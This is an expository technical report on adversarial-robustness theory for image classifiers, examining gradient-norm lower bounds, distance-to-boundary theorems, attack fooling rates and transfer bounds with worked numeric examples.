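# Lower Bounds on Input-Gradient Norms in Adversarial Robustness Theory, and Whether Trained Networks Satisfy Them

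## Adversarial examples and the gradient with respect to the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to see, and the classifier changes its label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have been trying to explain it since. Many of their explanations are theorems, and many of those theorems assume a gradient-norm lower bound, which means that the norm (the length) of the network's gradient with respect to its input stays above some positive number β. Under that condition, a short step in the right direction changes the network's output enough to flip its decision. Checking the condition is much harder than stating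 it.

### Scores, margins and small perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of K labels. For MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, d is 784, one number per pixel. A neural network computes a score for each class, f_1(x) to f_K(x), and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, without changing the order of the classes. The scores also depend on the network's weights, which training adjusts. An attacker changes only the input, so the notation can leave out the weights, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

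Let c be the class that the network predicts at x. The margin function is the score of that class minus the score of its strongest rival:

f(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x).

The margin f is positive while the prediction c stands, zero on the decision boundary, where c ties with another class, and negative once another class scores higher. The class c stays fixed as the input moves. With only two classes, f can be a single score whose sign is the label. Some papers use the true class instead of the predicted one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses such a margin, which is positive for correct answers and zero or negative for errors. The two versions agree wherever the network is right.

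To change an image's label, an attacker must reduce the margin to zero. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a short proof, without gradients, that if a change to an image flips its label, the margin beforehand was at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the resulting change in the scores. The remaining question is how much a small change in the input can change the scores.

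Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) call an attack of size ε successful if it adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that changes the classifier's label for x. This definition doesn't use the true label, but that makes little difference for an accurate classifier. The two usual norms are ℓ₂, the ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range at once.

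### Two gradients from one loss

Training reduces a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with weights θ does badly on input x with true label y. The derivatives of the loss with respect to θ are used to update the weights. The derivatives with respect to x, with θ held fixed, form the input gradient. For an image, this gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation computes both sets of derivatives.

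Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate adversarial training as choosing θ to minimize the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. The attack uses input gradients to perform the inner maximization, and training uses weight gradients to perform the outer minimization. A converged training run has a small average weight gradient, but we can't infer from that alone how steeply the margin falls as the input moves. From here on, "gradient" by itself means an input gradient.

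### How far a step of size ε can move the output

Take any differentiable function g of the input, such as the margin or the loss. For a small perturbation,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where the dot product multiplies each coordinate of δ by the matching derivative and adds up the results. An attacker with a budget of ε looks for the δ that makes this sum as large as possible. The largest value is ε times the dual norm of ∇g(x), and this is true by definition, since the dual norm of a vector v is the maximum of v · δ over all δ of size at most 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the result for the loss: to first order, the best attack of size ε raises it by ε times the dual norm of its gradient.

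Under an ℓ₂ limit, the dual norm is also the ℓ₂ norm, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds v · δ by ‖v‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along v. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative. Coordinate i then contributes ε|v_i| and the total is ε‖v‖₁, so the dual norm is the ℓ₁ norm. In general, the dual of the ℓ_p norm is the ℓ_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1, the best ℓ₂ step is (0.06, −0.08), which changes g by 0.5, and the best ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1), which changes g by 0.7.

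The gradient's ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms can differ greatly in high dimension. Suppose each of the 784 derivatives at an MNIST image has size 0.01. The gradient's ℓ₂ norm is then 0.28, and its ℓ₁ norm is 7.84, which is 28 times as large. Much of this difference reflects how the norms measure perturbations. A perturbation that moves every pixel by 0.1 has ℓ∞ size 0.1 but ℓ₂ size 2.8, and multiplying 0.1 by the ℓ₁ gradient norm or 2.8 by the ℓ₂ gradient norm gives the same change, 0.784. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescale ε between norms for this reason. A bound of the form "gradient norm at least β" is still ambiguous unless it specifies the norm.

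The same example shows why an attacker uses the gradient. If each of the 784 pixels moves by 0.1 with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.028, compared with 0.784 for the aligned step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed this difference in training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86 to 90% of gradient-based adversarial examples, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

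Applied to the margin function, the estimate becomes a distance. The attacker must bring f down from f(x) to zero, and each unit of distance lowers it by about the dual norm of ∇f(x), so the boundary should lie at a distance of about

f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

This is the margin ratio, which is exact when the scores are linear in the input. For other networks, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies it repeatedly, stepping to the linear estimate of the boundary and recomputing the gradient there until the label changes. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs, the resulting perturbations had an average length of about 0.2% of the image's length.

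With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest decision boundary. If a class trails the top score by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance, its boundary is 10 units away. The boundary for a class that trails by 2 is only 2 units away if the gap closes at a rate of 1. DeepFool therefore divides the gap by the rate for every competing class and takes the smallest result.

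All of this reasoning is first-order. The gradient can change over a step of finite length, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms may then dominate, although the first-order term dominated in their own experiments. To rule this possibility out, the proofs assume some form of gradient stability, meaning that the gradient changes little within the radius of the attack.

Two common attacks apply the ℓ∞ solution to the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step from x to x + ε sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of Mądry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

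For logistic regression, a two-class model whose score is linear, one FGSM step is the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

### The loss gradient can vanish while the margin gradient does not

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the loss, whereas the distance to the boundary depends on the gradient of the margin. For two classes the link between the two is simple. Let f be the margin in favour of the true class. The logistic loss is L = log(1 + exp(−f)), and the chain rule gives

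∇L = −1/(1 + exp(f)) × ∇f.

The loss gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by the negative of the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. This probability shrinks exponentially as the model becomes confident, an effect known as saturation. In the table, the norm of the margin gradient stays at 2 while the margin grows.

| Margin f | Factor 1/(1 + exp(f)) | Norm of loss gradient | Margin ratio |
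|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00009 | 5 |

In the last row the loss gradient is nearly zero, at 0.00009 per unit of distance, but the estimated distance to the boundary is only 5. The loss at the boundary is log 2, about 0.69, so extrapolating linearly from the loss would put the boundary roughly 7,600 away. This discrepancy can occur even when the network's score is linear in the input, in which case the curvature comes entirely from the logistic function. A tiny loss gradient alone is therefore no evidence that the boundary is far away.

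The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for several classes, behaves in much the same way. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it as log(1 + Σ exp(f_k − f_y)), where y is the true class and the sum runs over the others. Its input gradient is the sum of the gradients of f_k − f_y, each weighted by the predicted probability of class k. The weights add up to one minus the probability of the true class, so the whole sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident in that class. With more than two classes, the terms can also point in opposing directions and partly cancel.

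In exact arithmetic, the shrinkage would not affect FGSM, because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change the signs of its entries. However, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how rounding in finite arithmetic can make the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero, so its sign gives no direction. This is a form of gradient masking, and it helps explain why PGD on the cross-entropy loss often makes networks look more robust than they are, as *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes. The usual remedy is to use a loss based on differences between scores instead.

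The margin gradient has its own weakness as a measure because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the last row of the table to f = 100 with a gradient norm of 20, but it changes no labels and leaves the margin ratio at 5. Rescaling can therefore make any nonzero margin gradient arbitrarily large without moving the boundary, so a lower bound β is meaningful only relative to the size of f.

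### Upper bounds for robustness, lower bounds for vulnerability

Hein and Andriushchenko prove robustness from an upper bound on the margin gradient. If the score differences f_c − f_j have gradients of norm at most M throughout a ball around x, then no perturbation inside the ball that is shorter than the smallest difference at x divided by M can change the label, because none of the differences can fall to zero over that distance. For example, if the margin is 10 and the gradient norm never exceeds 2 within a radius of 5, no perturbation shorter than 5 changes the label. A lower bound limits how far away the decision boundary can be. With the same margin of 10, if the gradient norm stays at 2 or more as the attacker follows the gradient downhill, the boundary is at most 5 away.

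Upper bounds on the input-gradient norm are easier to obtain than lower bounds. The product of the norms of a network's weight matrices is always an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere. This bound may be too loose to be useful in practice. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) found products between 10¹² and 10²³ for networks whose largest measured gradients were of the order of ten. No such product gives a lower bound for the common ReLU networks, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit in that state has slope zero and passes on no gradient, and whether enough of the other units remain active depends on the weights and on the input.

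Theorists either assume a lower bound on the norm of the input gradient or prove one for networks that are easier to analyse. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) assumes that the norm is at least β for all but a fraction γ of the inputs on one side of the decision boundary, a condition it calls "strong gradients". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a lower bound for untrained convolutional networks with random weights, and deduces that a single short gradient step flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. Convolutional networks are common in image recognition.

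People deploy trained networks, and training changes the weights without enforcing any particular β, so these networks may not satisfy the lower bounds that the vulnerability proofs need. For the loss gradient, the table already gives much of the answer, since a network that fits its data with large margins will violate any fixed bound large enough to be useful. For the margin gradient, whether trained networks satisfy such a bound is still an open question, both theoretically and empirically.

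## What a lower bound on the gradient proves

What a lower bound on the gradient norm proves depends on where it holds. The gradient may be large at the attacker's starting point but disappear a short distance away, whereas a bound that holds over a whole decision region guarantees that the boundary is close to the input. As before, f is the margin function and x is an input with f(x) > 0. Lengths are Euclidean except where ℓ∞ appears.

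### Four forms of the bound

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ g at one input x |
| Local | ‖∇f(u)‖ ≥ β at every point u within distance r of x where f(u) > 0 |
| Uniform | ‖∇f(u)‖ ≥ β at every point u where f(u) > 0 |
| Probabilistic | ‖∇f(X)‖ ≥ β with probability at least 1 − γ, for a random input X from the data with f(X) > 0 |

Dohmatob and colleagues use the last two. They call the probabilistic form "strong gradients" and describe the uniform form, "uniformly strong gradients", as a special case of it. The special case is γ = 0, as the version of their paper published in 2023 states. The 2022 preprint mistakenly gives γ = 1, which the definition excludes. With γ = 1 the condition would only have to hold with probability at least zero, so every network would satisfy it.

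Even with γ = 0, this form is weaker than the uniform one, because it covers only the inputs that the data distribution produces. The uniform form also covers the rest of the region, including noise patterns that no camera would record. An attacker who starts from a photograph moves through such points, so the gradient there matters.

### From a gradient bound to a distance

If f is continuously differentiable and ‖∇f‖ ≥ β wherever f is positive within distance f(x)/β of x, then the decision boundary lies within that distance of x.

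To prove this, start at x and move at unit speed in the direction of steepest descent:

x′(t) = −∇f(x(t)) / ‖∇f(x(t))‖, with x(0) = x.

By the chain rule, the margin changes at the rate

∇f(x(t)) · x′(t) = −‖∇f(x(t))‖ ≤ −β.

After time t the margin is therefore at most f(x) − βt, so it reaches zero by t = f(x)/β. Because the path moves at unit speed, its length up to that point is at most f(x)/β. If the path bends, the straight-line distance from x to its endpoint is less than its length.

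The path cannot stall, because the gradient is nonzero wherever f is positive in the ball. It also cannot leave the ball before time f(x)/β, so a local bound with r = f(x)/β is enough, and the gradient may vanish anywhere outside the ball. For example, if the margin is 3, β is 1.5, and the bound holds within a radius of 2, then the boundary lies within that radius. If the bound holds only within a radius of 1, the attacker can be sure of lowering the margin to 1.5 or less, but not necessarily to zero.

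When the inputs are images, the path may also end at a point that is not a valid image, because nothing in the proof keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

Optimization theorists call such a result an error bound. In their applications, f measures how badly a point violates a constraint, and the error bound uses the size of the violation to limit how far the point can be from the set of points that satisfy the constraint. Dohmatob and colleagues take the distance theorem from this literature and credit it to Dominique Azé and Jean-Noël Corvellec, whose 2004 paper *Characterizations of error bounds for lower semicontinuous functions on metric spaces* works with the strong slope. The strong slope is the fastest rate at which f decreases as one moves away from a point, or zero if the point is a local minimum. For a smooth function it equals the gradient norm, but it also exists at kinks, where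 there is no gradient.

Their main theorem is an equivalence for points whose margin f lies between zero and some upper value. The slope is at least β at all these points exactly when the distance from each point to every lower level of the margin, down to zero, is at most the fall in margin divided by β. The theorem does not assume that f reaches zero anywhere. A positive lower bound on the slope over the whole range implies that inputs with f ≤ 0 exist. *Global and local error bounds* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a global version of the slope and adds other equivalent conditions, including one on uniform descent.

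*Curves of Descent* (Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis, 2012) gives a short proof of the version for a ball. The proof uses Ekeland's variational principle, a standard tool for finding points where a function is nearly flat, instead of following a path. For any ρ slightly below β, the principle gives a point within f(x)/ρ of x where max(f, 0) has slope at most ρ. If f were positive at that point, the slope would be at least β, which is greater than ρ, so f ≤ 0 there. Letting ρ approach β gives the theorem. The survey *Metric Regularity. Theory and Applications* (2015) extends the result from balls to any open set, provided that f(x) is less than β times the distance from x to the outside of the set.

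These proofs work for any norm. For example, if the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient is at least β, the boundary lies within ℓ∞ distance f(x)/β of x.

The output of a ReLU network has kinks where the gradient does not exist, and without some control over them, a lower bound on the gradient norm everywhere else does not guarantee that the output reaches zero. For example, f(x) = |x| + 1 is a ReLU network with two hidden units. Its derivative is 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist. A descent path from x = 3 stops at x = 0 with f = 1, and f never reaches zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Azé and Corvellec, because the strong slope at the kink is zero.

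A network that violates the lower bound falls outside the theorem, but it isn't necessarily robust. The equivalence concerns every level of the margin, so the boundary can be close to x even if the slope bound fails. For example, the margin function may be flat around x and drop steeply nearby.

### The mirror bound

Hein and Andriushchenko prove a bound in the other direction. If M is the Lipschitz constant of f, no perturbation shorter than f(x)/M can flip the decision. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, state the bound for a loss, and one of their losses is the negative of the margin.

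Together the two results put the boundary in an interval:

f(x)/M ≤ distance to the boundary ≤ f(x)/β.

With a margin of 3, M = 6 and β = 1.5, the boundary is between 0.5 and 2 away. For a linear score, M equals β, so the interval shrinks to a single value. Certifying robustness requires M to limit the descent in every direction, because the attacker may choose any of them, while proving vulnerability requires only one descending path.

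If f is convex, Dohmatob and colleagues show that the margin ratio can replace f(x)/M as the lower limit. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so moving away from x reduces f by at most the gradient norm at x times the distance moved. For example, f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2 is positive outside the unit ball and has gradient x. Its gradient norm is more than 1 throughout the positive region, so β = 1. At distance 3 from the origin, the margin is 4 and the gradient norm is 3, which gives a lower limit of 1.33 and an upper limit of 4. The true distance is 2.

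### When the bound holds only at x

A pointwise bound can replace the local one if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose ∇f is L-Lipschitz, which means that

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

for all points u and v. Here L is a number that limits the curvature of f, not the training loss. If ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ g and f(x) ≤ g²/(2L), then the boundary lies within 2f(x)/g.

For the proof, move from x in a straight line along −∇f(x). The margin falls at a rate of at least g at the start. After a distance t the gradient has changed by at most Lt, so the rate is still at least g − Lt. Adding up these rates over a distance s gives

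f after the step ≤ f(x) − gs + Ls²/2.

With s = 2f(x)/g, the right-hand side equals −f(x) + 2Lf(x)²/g², which is zero or negative exactly when f(x) ≤ g²/(2L). This limit arises because the guaranteed rate of descent falls to zero after a distance of g/L, by which point the margin is guaranteed to have fallen by only g²/(2L). An attacker who needs a larger fall is not guaranteed to achieve it.

If g = 2 and L = 4, the result applies to margins of up to 0.5. For a margin of 0.3, the step 2f(x)/g shows that the boundary lies within 0.3 of x. Solving the quadratic exactly tightens this bound to 0.184. If the gradient norm at x is exactly 2, the margin ratio is 0.15.

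Finlay and Oberman's second bound is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. They subtract the largest possible error of the linear approximation from the margin, then divide by the gradient norm. If the result is at least ε, no perturbation shorter than ε succeeds. Under the curvature limit, this error is at most Lε²/2, so in the same example the boundary is at least 0.132 away. The first-order estimate of the distance was 0.15, and the curvature limit guarantees that it is between 0.132 and 0.184.

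If the margin is raised to 0.6, the function f(s) = 0.6 − 2s + 2s² has slope −2 at s = 0 and second derivative 4, so it matches g and L. Its minimum is 0.1, at s = 0.5, so it never reaches zero. The threshold g²/(2L) therefore cannot be raised in one dimension.

The distance theorem also gives a version of this result. Within distance g/(2L) of x, the gradient norm is at least g/2, so the theorem again puts the boundary within 2f(x)/g of x. This argument requires 2f(x)/g to be at most g/(2L), which means f(x) ≤ g²/(4L), half the threshold of the direct proof.

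Finlay and Oberman point out that M and the approximation error can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. They sample both from data and extrapolate with an extreme-value distribution, so their figures for real networks are estimates, not certificates. A value of L for a trained network is also only an estimate.

### The share of inputs an attacker can flip

Dohmatob and colleagues turn the distances into counts. They consider a two-class classifier and define the fooling rate FR(V; ε) as the share of inputs with f > 0 that the attacker can move to f ≤ 0 by adding a vector of length at most ε from a subspace V. The subspace contains the directions open to the attacker. If V is the whole input space, the uniform bound gives

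FR(whole space; ε) ≥ P(f(X) ≤ βε | f(X) > 0).

This follows from the distance theorem, because every input with a margin of at most βε lies within ε of the decision boundary. If β = 1.5 and 70% of the inputs have margins of at most 3, a perturbation budget of ε = 2 is enough to flip the classification of at least 70% of the inputs.

The paper focuses mainly on smaller subspaces. Attackers who can only query a network, without access to its gradients, often search in few directions and still succeed. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that changes as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 input coordinates of an ImageNet photograph and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

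A lower bound on the full gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack restricted to a subspace V will succeed, because the gradient's component in V can vanish along the attacker's path. Take f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2 in the plane again, and let the attacker move only horizontally from the point (3, 2). The gradient there is (3, 2), so its horizontal component is 83% of its length. But the horizontal line at height 2 never meets the unit disc. At (0, 2) the gradient is vertical, and no horizontal move lowers f.

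The theorem therefore needs a condition on V. A subspace V is (α, δ)-viable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the projection of the unit vector ∇f(X)/‖∇f(X)‖ onto V has length at least α. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space is viable with α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2exp(−t²d/2), for any t between 0 and √(k/d). For MNIST, where d = 784, taking k = 196 and t = 0.1 gives α = 0.4 and δ ≈ 0.04, so a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions captures at least 40% of the gradient's length with probability at least about 0.96.

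An attacker who knows something about the gradients can do better. Dohmatob and colleagues collect the gradient directions at many inputs and take the k directions that account for most of their squared length. If these k directions account for a share s of the squared length, the subspace is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). For s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, δ is about 0.13, however small k is. This explains why a few fixed perturbation directions can work for many inputs when the network's gradients tend to point the same way.

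With an L-Lipschitz gradient, an (α, δ)-viable subspace and no lower bound on the gradient at all, the theorem is

average FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(X) ≤ min(αε/2, α²‖∇f(X)‖/(2L)) | f(X) > 0) − δ,

where m is the margin ratio and the average is over V if V is random. The first term in the minimum ensures that the step fits the budget, and the second ensures that curvature does not stop the descent too early. It is the pointwise result again, with α‖∇f(X)‖ in place of g.

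The probabilistic bound removes the second term. If ‖∇f(X)‖ ≥ β for all but a fraction γ of the inputs and ε ≤ αβ/L, then αε/2 is always the smaller term for the remaining inputs, and

average FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2 | f(X) > 0) − δ − γ.

Suppose β = 2, L = 4 and γ = 0.05, with the random subspace for MNIST above. The budget can then be as large as 0.2, and an input counts toward the theorem's bound if its margin ratio is at most 0.04. If 60% of the inputs qualify, the attacker flips at least 51% on average.

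Dohmatob and colleagues note that they cannot drop the limit ε ≤ αβ/L in general, and the unit disc shows why. At (3, 2), the margin ratio is 1.66 and α is 0.83, so with β = L = 1 the limit is 0.83. Without the limit, the formula would predict a flip at ε = 4, although no horizontal step of any length succeeds. A larger budget never hurts the attacker, so the guarantee at the limit still holds for larger ε, but it does not improve.

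ReLU networks don't satisfy the Lipschitz condition, since their gradient jumps at the kinks. For these networks the paper assumes instead that the gradient changes by at most θ within a radius R. If α > θ/β and ε ≤ R, the average fooling rate is at least

P(m(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε | f(X) > 0) − δ − γ.

For α = 0.4, β = 2 and θ = 0.2, the threshold on the margin ratio is 0.3ε, compared with 0.2ε in the Lipschitz version. Here β determines how much the gradient can vary before the theorem stops applying. With β = 0.4, the theorem would not apply because the same θ would be too large for this α. This form of gradient stability also excludes |x| + 1, whose gradient changes by 2 across the kink.

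### Testing the assumption on simple functions

The function f(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(100x) is a constant with a fine ripple. Its slope at x = 0 is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the margin ratio puts the boundary at a distance of 1. But f never falls below 0.99, so there is no boundary. The distance theorem does not apply, because it needs a positive lower bound β on the slope throughout a ball of radius f(x)/β, and the slope reaches zero at a distance of 0.016. The curvature version applies, but the second derivative reaches 100, so L = 100 and the guaranteed fall is only 1/(2 × 100) = 0.005, far less than the margin of 1.

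The ripple also shows that the probabilistic bound with γ = 0 does not imply the uniform bound. Suppose all the data lie at multiples of 2π/100, where the slope is exactly 1. The probabilistic bound then holds with β = 1 and γ = 0, but no budget flips any input. If this bound were enough for the full-space theorem, a budget of 1 would flip every input. A researcher who measures large gradients at every test image has established only the probabilistic bound, and needs evidence of gradient stability before drawing any conclusion about the boundary.

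The uniform bound fails when the region where f is positive is bounded and f is smooth and falls to zero along the region's whole edge. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a maximum, and since f is zero on the edge, the maximum lies in the interior. The gradient is zero there, so no positive β works. In the preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues, the warm-up example for bounded regions is the unit ball with f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2, whose gradient vanishes at the centre. The uniform bound does hold for −f outside the ball, so the same boundary can satisfy the condition for one class and violate it for the other.

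The argument has exceptions. For a linear classifier, the positive region is an unbounded half-space and the gradient never vanishes. For images, the region may extend to the limits of the pixel range, and the maximum may lie there with a nonzero gradient.

The zero gradient at the centre does not protect the inputs in the ball either. Every point in the ball, even the centre, where the margin ratio is infinite, is within distance 1 of the boundary. The preprint proves a stronger result by comparing volumes instead of following gradients. If the inputs are uniformly distributed in the ball, moving all of them by ε in any one direction leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) inside. For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, a single fixed perturbation flips at least 98% of the inputs.

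The probabilistic bound holds easily in this example. The gradient norm at x is ‖x‖, and in high dimension almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. The fraction of inputs with a gradient norm below 0.9 is 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶. The uniform bound fails because of inputs too rare to appear in any data set. This is a good reason to use the probabilistic bound together with gradient stability, as the subspace theorems do.

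Multiplying f by a constant changes β but not the classifier. It also multiplies L and M by that constant, so all the distances above and the limit αβ/L stay the same. Finlay and Oberman use this reasoning to argue that a defence does not improve robustness if it shrinks the gradients and the gap to misclassification together.

Nonlinear rescaling is more troublesome because it can loosen the bound without changing the classifier. If φ is a smooth increasing function with φ(0) = 0, then φ(f) has the same sign as f, so it defines the same classifier. By the chain rule for slopes in *A stroll in the jungle of error bounds* (2017), the slope of φ(f) is φ′(f) times the slope of f. If f is linear with gradient norm 2 and the margin at x is 5, the distance theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary, 2.5. We can rescale f to the probability of the predicted class minus one half, which is 0.493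 at x. Its gradient norm at x is 0.0133, the smallest value on the way to the boundary, so the theorem only places the boundary within a distance of 37.

The discrepancy disappears if the lower bound can vary with the value of f. If the slope is at least β(s) wherever f equals s, the descent argument bounds the distance above by the integral of 1/β(s) from 0 to f(x), which is the same for f and φ(f). But most of the vulnerability theorems use a single constant, so their results depend heavily on whether f is a difference of scores or of probabilities.

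## Theorems on transfer, attack convergence and adversarial training that divide by the gradient norm

The distance theorem uses a gradient-norm lower bound to show that adversarial examples exist close to an input. Other theorems address whether an adversarial example made for one network fools another, how well an attack estimates the distance to the boundary, and how smoothly adversarial training runs. Many of these also divide by a gradient norm. Below, ℓ(x, y) is the loss at input x for label y, and L again limits how fast the relevant input gradient can change.

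### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if an attacker computes it on one network, the surrogate F, and it also fools another, the target G. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants both networks to output a chosen wrong label t. The attack adds a δ of Euclidean length at most ε and succeeds on F with probability at least 1 − α. The two networks have error rates η_F and η_G on clean inputs, and S is the smallest cosine similarity between their loss gradients over all inputs and labels. With the signs of two constants flipped for readability, the theorem is

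P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − a_F(1 − α)]/(ε − a_G) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − a_G)] √(2 − 2S).

The gradient norms are inside a_F and a_G. Write Δ(x) for the loss for label t at x minus the lowest loss for any label at x + δ. Then

a_F = min over x of (Δ_F(x) − Lε²/2) / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, t)‖,

a_G = max over x of (Δ_G(x) + Lε²/2) / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, t)‖.

By a Taylor expansion, any successful attack on F moves the input a distance of at least a_F against the surrogate's gradient, and moving any input a distance a_G against the target's gradient is enough to fool G. The cosine similarity relates the two gradient directions, and Markov's inequality turns the average distance moved into a probability.

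Markov's inequality requires ε − a_G to be positive, which means that at every input

‖∇ℓ_G(x, t)‖ > (Δ_G(x) + Lε²/2) / ε.

This is a gradient-norm lower bound on the target. Yang and colleagues don't list it among the theorem's assumptions, but they rely on it when they interpret the result, calling the gradient magnitude "relatively large". The bound is hard to meet. If the target's loss for label t is 6 at x and its lowest loss at x + δ is 0.5, then with ε = 0.5 the gradient norm must exceed 11, even without the curvature term. If the gradient norm tends to zero at a single input while Δ_G stays positive there, a_G grows without limit and the theorem no longer applies.

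The surrogate needs no such assumption. An attack of length ε can move at most ε downhill, so if it succeeds on F, a_F is at most ε and the surrogate's gradient cannot be too small.

Even when the denominator is positive, the bound is above zero only if a_F is greater than a_G. Suppose G is an exact copy of F, so every adversarial example transfers. Then a_F is the minimum and a_G is the maximum of nearly the same fraction, so a_F ≤ a_G and the theorem's lower bound on the transfer probability is zero or less. The theorem supports the idea that similar gradients help transfer, but it is not a good way to estimate how often transfer happens.

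A vanishing gradient also affects S. Within a tiny neighbourhood of an isolated minimum or maximum of ℓ_G with a nonsingular Hessian, the target's gradient points in every direction. If the surrogate's gradient is nonzero at even one such point in the input space, the cosine similarity gets arbitrarily close to −1 near it, so the square root approaches 2 and the bound becomes negative.

Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on transfer, which uses the largest gradient norm B instead:

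P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − Lε²).

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the average losses on clean data, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to label t at any input, and S′ is the largest cosine similarity. The denominator must be positive. Small gradients tighten this bound, and as B tends to zero, the similarity between the networks stops affecting it.

Their training method, based on the upper bound, trains several networks together and penalizes both the similarity between the networks' gradients and the gradient norms. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they attacked the ensembles with 50 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. The ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm at each training input raised this to 15.7%, and penalizing the largest gradient norm found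 in a neighbourhood of the input raised it to 50.5%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, revise the lower bound for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. Their constant for the target is

c_G = max over (x, y) of (min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_G(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_G(x, y) + σ_G ε²/2) / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖,

where y is the true label and σ_G is the largest curvature of the loss at any data point. The theorem divides by ε − c_G, so c_G must again be smaller than ε. Zhang and colleagues also justify this by describing the gradient magnitude as relatively large.

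The targeted theorem divides by the norm of the loss gradient for a wrong label. When the network is confident in the right class, that gradient is close to the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores, so confidence does not shrink it. The untargeted theorem instead uses the loss gradient for the true label, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows more confident in that label.

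The two-class network from the start of the report has a linear score, a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of norm 2. A step of length 6 straight towards the boundary brings the margin to −2, so the attack works on both the network and a copy of it. The loss for the wrong label is then 0.127, and the loss gradient at the starting point has norm 0.00009. Even without the curvature term, c_G is at least 1,400, but the theorem requires it to be below 6.

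The revision also bounds the curvature only at data points instead of over the whole input space. This makes the constant easier to measure, but the Taylor expansion requires the bound to hold all the way from x to x + δ, and the data distribution generally doesn't produce perturbed images. In the linear-score example, the curvature of the loss is about 0.0002 at the data point and 1 at the boundary.

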